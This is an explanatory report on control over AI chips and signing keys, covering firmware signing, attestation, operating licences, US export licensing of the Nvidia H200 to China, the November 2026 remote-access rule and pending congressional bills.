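# Who Controls AI Chips and Signing Keys: Chip Licensing, Model Signing and Accountable Authority

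## Chips, keys and what makes an authority a single point of control

AI chips are processors specialised for the heavy parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. A signing key is a secret number that lets its holder mark a program, a chip or an AI model as genuine or approved, in a way that anyone can check and nobody else can imitate. A few companies and government offices control the supply of the most advanced chips, and the chip makers hold keys that determine which low-level software those chips will run. Most of this power currently comes from manufacturing and export law. Some researchers and legislators want to extend it with keys, so that an authority could still control a chip after it is sold.

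Chips attract this attention because they can't be copied like files. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that data and algorithms spread easily around the world, while a chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another. By their figures, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them leaves nearly all other computing unaffected. Because these chips are such a narrow category, a single refusal from the right party can also leave a developer without compute, the computing capacity that AI work needs.

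### One chip, from design to running a model

Suppose a company outside the United States has ordered an Nvidia H200 chip. Nvidia designs the chip, so it decides whether the product exists, what it can do and who may buy it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it, printing the circuits onto silicon with machines from the Dutch firm ASML and a few other suppliers. TSMC can decline the order or put another customer first, and ASML could have declined to sell TSMC the machine. The processor must then be packaged, which means joining it to its memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, no other firm currently offers it at comparable scale or yield.

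Nvidia, or a server maker that buys from Nvidia, then chooses among customers. A place in the queue is valuable. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) mentions past lead times of more than twelve months for some supplies, and two direct customers accounted for 36% of Nvidia's revenue that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that issues export licences, can refuse permission to ship, and the buyer's own government can refuse the import.

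After the chip is delivered, Nvidia again has some control when someone switches it on, because the chip starts only with firmware (its built-in low-level software) that carries Nvidia's signature. A cloud company that owns the chip and rents it out can close a customer's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing chips by how ready they are, and lists this one among those already deployable. At the last step, the model's developer can withhold the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or set conditions on their use. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, nobody can refuse access at this step.

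TSMC's refusal affects chips that have not been made yet, and BIS's affects a chip that has not crossed a border. The cloud company's affects one user, while the chip keeps working for somebody else. Hardly any of these refusals affects a chip already in its owner's building, and control over such a chip requires cryptography.

### Hashes, keys and signatures in a small example

Suppose a chip maker writes firmware that consists of four numbers: 12, 7, 19 and 3.

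A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed recipe computes from a file. The recipe here is to add up the numbers, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. The sum is 41, so the fingerprint is 8. Change the 19 to a 20 and the fingerprint becomes 9. (As a hash this is useless outside a textbook, since swapping two of the numbers leaves the sum alone. With a real recipe such as SHA-384, finding a second file with the same fingerprint is infeasible.)

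The maker also has a public key, the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and a private key, the number 7, which it keeps secret. To sign the file, the maker raises the fingerprint, 8, to the power of the private key and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 8⁷ is 2,097,152, the remainder is 2, which is the digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key by raising it to the power 3, which gives 8 and matches the file's fingerprint. The same check on the altered file still gives 8, but that file's fingerprint is 9, so the mismatch shows that the file was changed.

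In this toy version anyone could work out the private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Subtracting one from each factor and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20. The private key is a number that, multiplied by 3, is one more than a multiple of 20, so 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21. The widely used RSA system uses the same arithmetic, with some padding, but its numbers have hundreds of digits. At the key size Nvidia uses, they have more than 900, and nobody has publicly factored one close to that size.

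A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed this exact file. It does not prove that the file is safe or that the signer had good reasons for signing it. A thief who learns the private key, the 7, can make signatures as valid as the maker's.

The person checking also needs to know that 33 and 3 are the maker's numbers and not an impostor's. They can learn this from a certificate, which is a signed statement, from someone whose key they already trust, that a certain public key belongs to a certain party. The signer may need a certificate too, so certificates form a chain that ends at a root key people trust without further proof. For one kind of key in its network switches, Nvidia has a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters below it, and then a separate authority for each manufacturing facility. These facility authorities certify the individual devices,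 so the factories never need the root key.

### Secure boot and attestation

In secure boot, a chip verifies the signature on its firmware every time it starts, and runs the firmware only if the check passes. The part that makes the first check is called the hardware root of trust, and nothing else in the chip checks it. Its program has to be stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, because otherwise an attacker could remove the check.

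The Linux kernel documentation, in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, describes the sequence on Hopper and Blackwell, two recent generations of Nvidia GPU:

1. When the power comes on, a small security processor starts from unchangeable memory inside the GPU, without any help from the host computer.
2. The driver, the program on the host that operates the GPU, waits until this processor is ready. It then sends a message with the location of the next piece of firmware, its SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
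3. The security processor checks the signature against the key and the hash. If they agree, it starts the firmware.
4. That firmware authenticates and launches the next piece.

The public key travels in the same message as the signature, so the chip also needs some fixed way of recognising the key. Otherwise a forger could send their own key with a matching signature. In practice, according to the Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU executes only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so even a customer who owns the chip cannot write new firmware and run it.

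Unlike secure boot, which works inside the machine, attestation informs people outside it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software that the hardware loaded at launch, with a chain back to the manufacturer's root of trust, so that a remote party can check what is running before relying on it. In the toy example, the chip would sign the statement "I started with fingerprint 8" with its own key, and a customer in another country would compare the 8 with the maker's published value.

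On a real H100 GPU this takes more steps. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced them in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. Each GPU receives a unique identity key during manufacture, stored in fuses in the silicon. At start-up the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports. The customer's checking program collects a chain of five certificates linking this second key to Nvidia's root. It replaces the root certificate it received with its own stored copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. After these checks, it requests the report, which has room for 64 measurements, and compares each measurement with reference values that it also fetches from Nvidia.

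Only the chip holds its private key, as Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* explains for one of its systems. Yet the customer depends on Nvidia for the root certificate, the list of good values and the revocation status. If Nvidia wrongly revoked a chip's certificate, that chip would fail the check everywhere. The failure would not itself stop the chip, because the customer decides what to do with a failed report, and the same hardware also runs in an ordinary mode without attestation. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also distinguishes verification, which lets a user prove a claim about a chip, from enforcement, which needs a further mechanism that blocks the chip.

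Nvidia built these features to protect a tenant's data from the company that hosts the machine, and the threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A regulator has to worry about such attacks because the chip's owner has physical access to it and years to work on it.

### Two meanings of "licence"

An export licence is legal permission for a company to ship a controlled chip to a given buyer or country. Officials issue licences and enforce the requirement through customs checks, courts and fines. In April 2025, for example, the US government told Nvidia that exports to China of the H20, its chip for that market, now needed a licence. Demand fell away, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In August the government granted some licences, and Nvidia made about $60 million in sales under them. In February 2026 the government licensed small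 quantities of the more powerful H200 for specific Chinese customers, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff on arrival. Six months later Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre compute revenue from China.

An operating licence is a digital message that a chip reads. O'Gara and colleagues say explicitly that it is unrelated to export approval. The licence provider signs the message with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can modify. Without a valid message, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. O'Gara and colleagues describe the idea as closely related to secure boot, and the main addition is that the permission expires. Intel already sells some processor features this way, under the name Intel On Demand. For AI chips, CNAS described a licence key that either the manufacturer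 or a regulator would renew periodically.

If a government revokes an export licence after the chip has reached the buyer, the owner may face legal trouble, but the chip keeps working. The provider of an operating licence has more direct control, because the chip stops if the provider declines to renew the licence, without any inspector or judge having to act.

One authority could control both export licences and operating licences. CNAS suggested firmware updates that would tie an early form of operating licence to the terms of an export licence. Nvidia warns its shareholders that the US government may one day require mechanisms that track chips and disable or throttle them. An argument for or against "chip licensing" is hard to assess if the kind of licence is unclear.

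### Four powers and four tests

A single point of control is a party that can, acting alone, grant, refuse or withdraw something that others cannot easily get elsewhere. It can also rewrite the rules under which it makes those decisions.

The US government used all four powers over Nvidia's chips within about a year. It refused to allow H20 exports without a licence, in effect withdrawing a permission Nvidia had relied on, and later granted a few licences. It also set out to change the rules. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion rule, which would have put Nvidia's data-centre products under a worldwide licensing requirement, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The power over rules is easy to overlook because no individual buyer is refused. It may be the largest of the four because it affects people who didn't previously need permission.

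Powers on paper say little about how hard they bite. Four questions help with that.

- Can the holder act alone? A signature that one official can issue differs from one that needs three ministries. Formal independence is not enough, either: if a government can order a company to withhold its signature, the government has at least a share of the control.
- Is there a substitute, and how soon? A rival chip that arrives in two years is no help to a developer whose project ends in one.
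- Does the power last after sale? If not, owners can keep working with what they have while they argue, sue or look for another supplier.
- Can others see the power in use, and reverse it? A published refusal with a right of appeal is a very different thing from a server that silently stops answering.

The first two determine whether a single point of control exists, and the other two determine how dangerous it is. A court that can overturn a licensing office's decision within a week makes the office more accountable, but the office still has control until the court acts.

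Nvidia's firmware key makes the company a single point of control over new firmware for its GPUs. Nvidia can sign or refuse to sign without anyone else's agreement, and no other firm's signature will pass the chips' check. But a chip with valid firmware will keep starting even if Nvidia never signs another file. New firmware usually arrives with a new driver, as Gu and colleagues note, and an owner can put off installing that driver. In the architecture that CNAS sketched, however, a security module would block any chip without up-to-date firmware, so users would have to accept whatever the key holder signed next.

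### Failure, market share and vetoes

A single point of failure is a component or party whose error, loss or compromise breaks the whole system, whether or not it has any authority. The server that reports whether certificates have been revoked could be one. If it goes down, a checker that requires its response cannot complete an attestation, even though nobody decided to block it.

Writers on AI chips often treat a single point of control and a single point of failure as the same thing. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025, says the company's GPUs contain no kill switch and criticizes "single-point controls", arguing that kill switches create single points of failure. It prefers layered safeguards, so that no one vulnerability can shut a system down. This is sensible advice against hackers, but it would not stop a lawful holder from using the switch for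 a bad purpose, even if every safeguard worked. Nvidia also has a commercial stake, since it expects mandatory controls to hurt demand for its chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) addresses the risk that a physical attacker could defeat a firmware off-switch at a single weak spot. It proposes scattering thousands of independent security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to get around every one without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. This removes the single weak spot in the hardware, but if all the blocks accept licences from the same office, that office has as much control as before, and its control is more secure.

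A system can have a single point of failure even when no single authority controls it. Ansari warns of a single point of failure in designs that put enforcement into one guarded processor per chip, and separately warns that authority to disable chips remotely would be a "single point of geopolitical leverage". Several governments could share that authority and still depend on the guarded processor in each chip. Fixing a single point of failure requires redundancy and better security, while fixing a single point of control requires dividing authority and adding outside review.

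A chip supplier's control depends on what buyers could do if it refused to supply them, whereas market share measures what they choose today. Nvidia dominates AI chips, but it lists the risk that customers will buy from competitors or design their own chips, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have projects to do the latter. However, a rival chip that needs the same TSMC packaging as Nvidia's is a substitute only if Nvidia is the one refusing, because TSMC could block both chips.

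A mere veto is the power to block something without the power to grant it. When Nvidia filed its annual report, it had a US licence to sell H200s to China, but it had made no sales under the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Either government could block the sale, but neither could guarantee it. A veto affects a refused buyer in the same way as full control, but a veto holder cannot guarantee chips to a favoured buyer, because the other government can still object. Any claim about who has control must therefore specify what is being controlled. The US government is a single point of control over US export permission, but it has only a veto over whether an H200 ends up running in China.

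### Three invented cases

A hypothetical country has 90,000 AI chips and buys 30,000 a year. Each chip lasts three years, roughly the lifetime O'Gara and colleagues assume. Three authorities turn against the country.

| | Dominant supplier with rivals | Export regulator | Holder of the operating-licence key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute? | Two smaller rivals | None: the rule covers every maker | None: the chips accept one key |
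| Lasts after sale? | No | No | Yes, with renewal every seven days |
| Visible and reversible? | Buyers see it and can go elsewhere | Published, open to appeal | Neither, unless the law requires it |

Suppose a supplier sells 800,000 of the million chips sold worldwide each year, and it stops selling to a country that needs 30,000. Its rivals make the other 200,000, so supplying the country would take 15% of their current output. That would be expensive and inconvenient, but possible if they can expand production or reassign orders, so the supplier is not a single point of control over that country. If it refused ten such countries at once, however, they would need 300,000 chips from firms that make 200,000. A party can therefore lack control over any one buyer but come close to having it over many buyers at once, and a market-share figure does not show this.

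The regulator has more control because its rule covers all three makers, which makes it a single point of control over new chips. But the country still has 60,000 working chips after one year and 30,000 after two. The country can appeal, negotiate, keep its old machines running longer, or start a chip industry. In practice, the regulator would also have a little control over chips already delivered, since export rules can restrict their use, resale and repair. Those restrictions rely on legal penalties, so an owner willing to risk them can keep using the chips.

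If the key holder stops signing licences, the chips stop much sooner. With renewals spread evenly across the week, about 12,900 chips stop each day, so half the stock has stopped after three and a half days and all of it after seven. A friendly government cannot help by issuing its own licences, because the chips hold only one public key and nobody can change it. Replacement hardware could take a year. If an appeal court rules in the country's favour after a month, it can order the holder to sign again and the chips will restart, but the month of work is lost. Of the three authorities, only the key holder is a single point of control over chips people already own. This licensing mechanism has not been built for data-centre AI chips. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

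Operators inside the country also could not tell a deliberate refusal from an accident. If the signing office lost its key in a fire, the same 12,900 chips a day would stop working on the same schedule.

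## The companies and governments that can withhold AI chips

An AI chip passes through five stages of supply before anyone can rent time on it, and the first stage has only one supplier. Governments then decide which finished chips may cross a border. During 2026, the American government, the Chinese government and Nvidia each withheld the H200 chip from Chinese customers who wanted it.

### From lithography machines to rented chips

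Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Nikon and Canon in Japan sell machines that use longer wavelengths. Factories can print finer patterns with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses this method because it cannot buy EUV machines.

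TSMC leads the second stage, fabrication. The market researcher TrendForce estimated that TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025, with Samsung second at 7%. Estimates of TSMC's share for the most advanced processes are usually closer to 90%. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but engineers have to rework a chip designed for TSMC's process before either company can make it, which commonly takes more than a year.

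The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Three firms make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix's share of shipments at 62% in the second quarter of 2025, Micron's at 21% and Samsung's at 17%. Buyers can substitute one firm's memory for another's, but a buyer whom SK Hynix turned away would still need the other two to have memory to spare.

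At the design stage, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Estimates of its share of the AI chip market in 2025 ranged from around 60% of total computing power to 90% of sales. The estimates differ because Google and Amazon also design AI chips but put most of them in their own data centres, so those chips don't count as sales.

Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, and in October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of them. Anthropic also trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips. A large developer with engineers who can adapt its software could therefore survive Nvidia refusing to sell it chips. Switching to TPUs or Trainium would not help if TSMC refused to make chips for that developer, because TSMC manufactures both of them as well as Nvidia's.

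Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative outside American control. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, says that Nvidia's H200 still leads in software, in linking many chips together and in performance per watt, though the gap narrows when engineers tune everything around the Chinese chip. Production volume is a bigger problem. The memo cites an estimate that the American licensing policy of January 2026 would let Chinese firms buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. Chinese developers also seem to prefer Nvidia when they can get it. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all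 built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

Most users rent AI chips from a cloud company. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon had 30% of the cloud infrastructure market in the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. These shares cover all cloud computing, including storage and web hosting, so they are only a rough guide to each company's share of AI chip rental. Specialist firms known as neoclouds, which rent out almost only GPUs, have a larger share of that rental market than of cloud computing overall.

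### Adding up the shares

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. For high-bandwidth memory, the 2025 shares give

62² + 21² + 17² = 3,844 + 441 + 289 = 4,574.

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, is above 1,800. The three big cloud companies, with shares of 30%, 20% and 13%, contribute 900 + 400 + 169 = 1,469. If no other cloud company has more than 4%, the remaining 37% of the market adds at most 148, for a total of no more than about 1,620. By this measure, cloud customers have more choice than memory buyers.

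The calculation treats each company as an independent decision-maker, which is reasonable for pricing but less so for export control. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all answer to the US government. If an American order bound all three, they would act as one seller with 63% of the market, and that share alone would add 63² = 3,969 to the index. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so grouping the memory makers by home government raises their index from 4,574 to 79² + 21² = 6,682. An index based on companies therefore doesn't measure how much a government can withhold, which is a good deal more than any one of its companies can.

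### How the United States decides on an export licence

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American technology or software can also need an American licence, which is how BIS has authority over an H200 manufactured in Taiwan.

The exporter applies for a license by filing an electronic form that names the product, quantity, buyer and intended use, along with any evidence the rules require. A 1995 executive order gives the Departments of State, Defense and Energy the right to review applications, normally within 30 days. If the departments disagree, the Commerce Department official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the president. Applications are supposed to be resolved or referred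 to the president within 90 days. Nvidia says that the review and licensing of its H200 sales took more than half a year.

For some goods and destinations, the regulations set a "presumption of denial", so officials will almost certainly reject the application. A policy of "case-by-case review" gives the applicant a chance and officials wide discretion. Moving a product from one policy to the other can matter more than any individual licensing decision.

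An approved licence comes with conditions, such as a maximum quantity or a ban on resale. BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice. Before refusing an application, BIS tells the exporter why and allows 20 days for a reply. An exporter can appeal against a decision, but the appeal goes to the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS.

Exporters have little recourse in court either, because the 2018 act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. An exporter can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but it can't ask a judge to decide whether a refusal was reasonable. The same exemption lets BIS change its rules without seeking public comment first, as it did for the H200.

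Congress can rewrite the law, question officials and publish what they did. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the release of licensing records for Nvidia's and AMD's chips in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Licence applications are normally confidential. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* explains that the act lets the committee disclose them if it determines that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest". BIS said it had already given Congress the details of approved and rejected applications. The public got the official records at least six months after BIS granted the approvals, although Reuters had already named some of the buyers.

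### The H200: three chances to refuse

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The regulation followed on 15 January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below limits on both processing performance and memory speed. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits.

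To qualify, an exporter had to certify several things:

- Sales to China would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of what American customers had received.
- The buyer would screen its own customers, so that a banned company could not use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States would test a sample from each shipment before export.

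Tang and Tran are sceptical about the conditions that apply after delivery. A buyer can redirect chips once they are in China, or hide the real user behind a shell company, and American officials can do little to check.

The records that Congress published show how BIS used its discretion. According to Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips, and by May BIS had approved nearly 880,000, or about 26%. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. Tencent got its full 150,000, Baidu its 43,000 and the carmaker BYD its 4,000. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June, after the approvals. It is hard to see from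 the figures alone why Alibaba got 8% of its request and Tencent all of it, and BIS has no duty to explain the difference publicly.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing was admitting foreign chips selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones in a set ratio. Sales began in the quarter before August. In the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, from licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained around 10,000 H200s, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

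Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that Kress gave no reason, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. The timing suggests political pressure. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier, after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing called the espionage allegation unfounded. The board had reinstated Huang by 23 November, after Trump personally lobbied its directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

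An export licence permits a sale but doesn't require the seller to make it. Nvidia could contest a decision by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but American export law gave a Chinese customer no way to contest Nvidia's refusal to sell.

### The November rule on remote access

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that they cannot import. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. For years BIS had told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

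An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026 and open for comment until 19 January 2027, largely abandons that position. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China.

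The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so each H200 counts as 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units. Chinese customers of one data centre would therefore exceed the threshold with their 758th H200, or about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. Several data centres count as one if they share work "as a unified whole". The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and says the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

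Unlike ordinary export controls, this rule also covers chips that somebody has already bought. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever possesses the chips needs a licence, even if they had no part in importing them. Centres that already served such customers on a significant scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, provided that the exporter reports them to BIS.

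Exporters also have to know more about their customers' customers. According to WilmerHale, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation if a foreign data centre's operator will not or cannot say whom it serves. An operator that protects its clients' privacy may therefore be unable to find a willing supplier.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that middlemen there will pass them on. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The exemption gives the large American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals, since Microsoft could build a data centre in Johor without the chip licence a Malaysian company would need. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists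 the United Arab Emirates among the new destinations, with an exception for preapproved companies.

The rule also affects chip designers. Factories and packaging firms now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is approved or authorised, and designers from some countries, including Israel, cannot become authorised. An Israeli start-up without prior approval could therefore lose access to its own chips at TSMC, even if it has never dealt with a Chinese customer.

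BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It earlier supported a bill to extend its authority to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed one, and WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing law covers every part of the rule. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*) that Commerce's lawyers had once concluded that the department lacked this authority. BIS nonetheless maintains that a 2023 rule already made some remote access illegal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly derides that claim, since the 2023 text restricted chips "for an entity" in China without mentioning rented computing. Companies may now face investigation for following the old guidance.

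The rule also shows that other parts of the executive branch can tell BIS what to put in the licences it signs and the rules it publishes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The president had already made the decision about the H200 before BIS wrote anything.

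### What Congress may take back

The Commerce Department can currently allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress. Four bills would change this system. Three would move decisions from one institution to another. The fourth, the Chip Security Act, concerns tracking exported chips and would mainly add a duty for companies.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-calibre chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026. During that time, neither BIS nor the president could license such a sale, even as part of a trade deal. Lau and colleagues had described a revised November draft as a permanent ban, so the duration is worth checking when the final text appears. A bar at the Blackwell level would leave BIS in charge of licences for the H200, which is a generation older.

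The act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. How much power Congress would gain depends on the procedure. If a looser rule could take effect only after Congress voted for it, either chamber could block it by doing nothing. If Congress had to pass a resolution against the rule, the president could veto the resolution, and opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. The White House has also contributed provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres to the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

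The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. The Dutch government currently licenses much of what ASML exports, and the Japanese government does the same for the toolmaker Tokyo Electron. Under the bill, American officials would first negotiate with these allies for tighter limits on sales to China. If the talks failed, the administration would have to impose American controls on the foreign companies directly. An earlier version would have stopped ASML's staff from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened this to require American permission for the work.

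The Remote Access Security Act would write into law the power BIS has just claimed over rented chips. The House had passed it by February 2026, but it has not become law. Enacting it would remove much of the legal doubt about the November rule, but would not settle whether BIS may punish companies for what they did before.

The first two bills and the Chip Security Act are attached to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress treats as something it must pass. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three, although the AI Overwatch Act has remote-access provisions of its own. The defence bill's progress has been slow:

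1. In July 2026 the three measures were due to enter the Senate's version through a package of amendments, as Senator Jim Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) recorded.
2. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.
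3. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three measures in the final text. Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, Eastland's sources said.

As of 5 December 2026, none of the three is law. Congressional leaders have yet to release the final text of the annual defence bill, which both chambers must then pass and the president must sign. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass, but a chip measure can still be removed from it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's bill. The Act would have given American customers first claim on Nvidia's chips. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers takes office on 3 January, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

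### Who holds a single point of control

Judging these holders by the four tests from the opening section gives a different result from ranking them by market share. The table describes each holder as of early December 2026.

| | Can it act alone? | Is there a substitute, and how soon? | Does the power last after sale? | Can others see and reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | It can refuse alone, but many exports need Dutch permission | None for EUV machines | Partly, through servicing and spare parts | The customer sees it; only a contract gives a remedy |
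| TSMC | It can refuse alone, but American rules limit whom it may supply | Samsung or Intel, after a redesign | No | The customer sees it; only a contract gives a remedy |
| Nvidia | It can refuse alone, but sales to China need both governments | Google's or Amazon's chips for some developers, Huawei's in limited numbers | Only over new firmware | The H200 halt was public but unexplained |
| A large cloud | Yes, over its own customers | Another cloud, if it has chips to spare | Yes, because it rents and never sells | The customer sees it; only a contract gives a remedy |
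| Commerce Department | It issues the licence, but the White House can direct it | None for chips that fall under American rules | In law, though not in the hardware | Rules are public, licences usually are not, and courts rarely intervene |

ASML is the hardest company in the chip industry to replace, but its refusal to sell would take the longest to do harm. If it stopped selling EUV machines, TSMC would go on making chips with the ones it has. Withholding service as well would shorten the delay, because the machines need regular maintenance by specialists, which is why the maintenance clause in the Match Act was contested. A refusal by TSMC would be felt sooner. Nvidia, Google and Amazon would all need another manufacturer at once, and the two candidates could not take on all their orders.

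Nvidia has less leverage than one might expect from its revenue, at least over a developer like Anthropic that already uses other companies' chips. It has more leverage over a Chinese company because American rules block access to most of the alternatives.

Cloud providers can act fastest, because they can cut off a customer's access to chips within minutes. Tang and Tran note that providers already meter usage for billing, which would let them adjust access in real time. No single provider controls a customer who can switch to another, but switching gets harder if every provider has to apply the same American rule.

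The Commerce Department comes closest to passing all the tests for a single point of control over new chips, if it and the White House count as one party. No manufacturer offers a way around it for advanced chips that use American technology, and its decisions are hard to appeal. Since November it has also claimed authority over what owners do with chips they bought years ago. To use that authority, officials must still find out what happened and act on it, which they have not always done quickly. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times account summarised by Lau and colleagues. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on the Entity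 List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, about a year after the case moved to the Justice Department.

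## Tracking chips after they are sold

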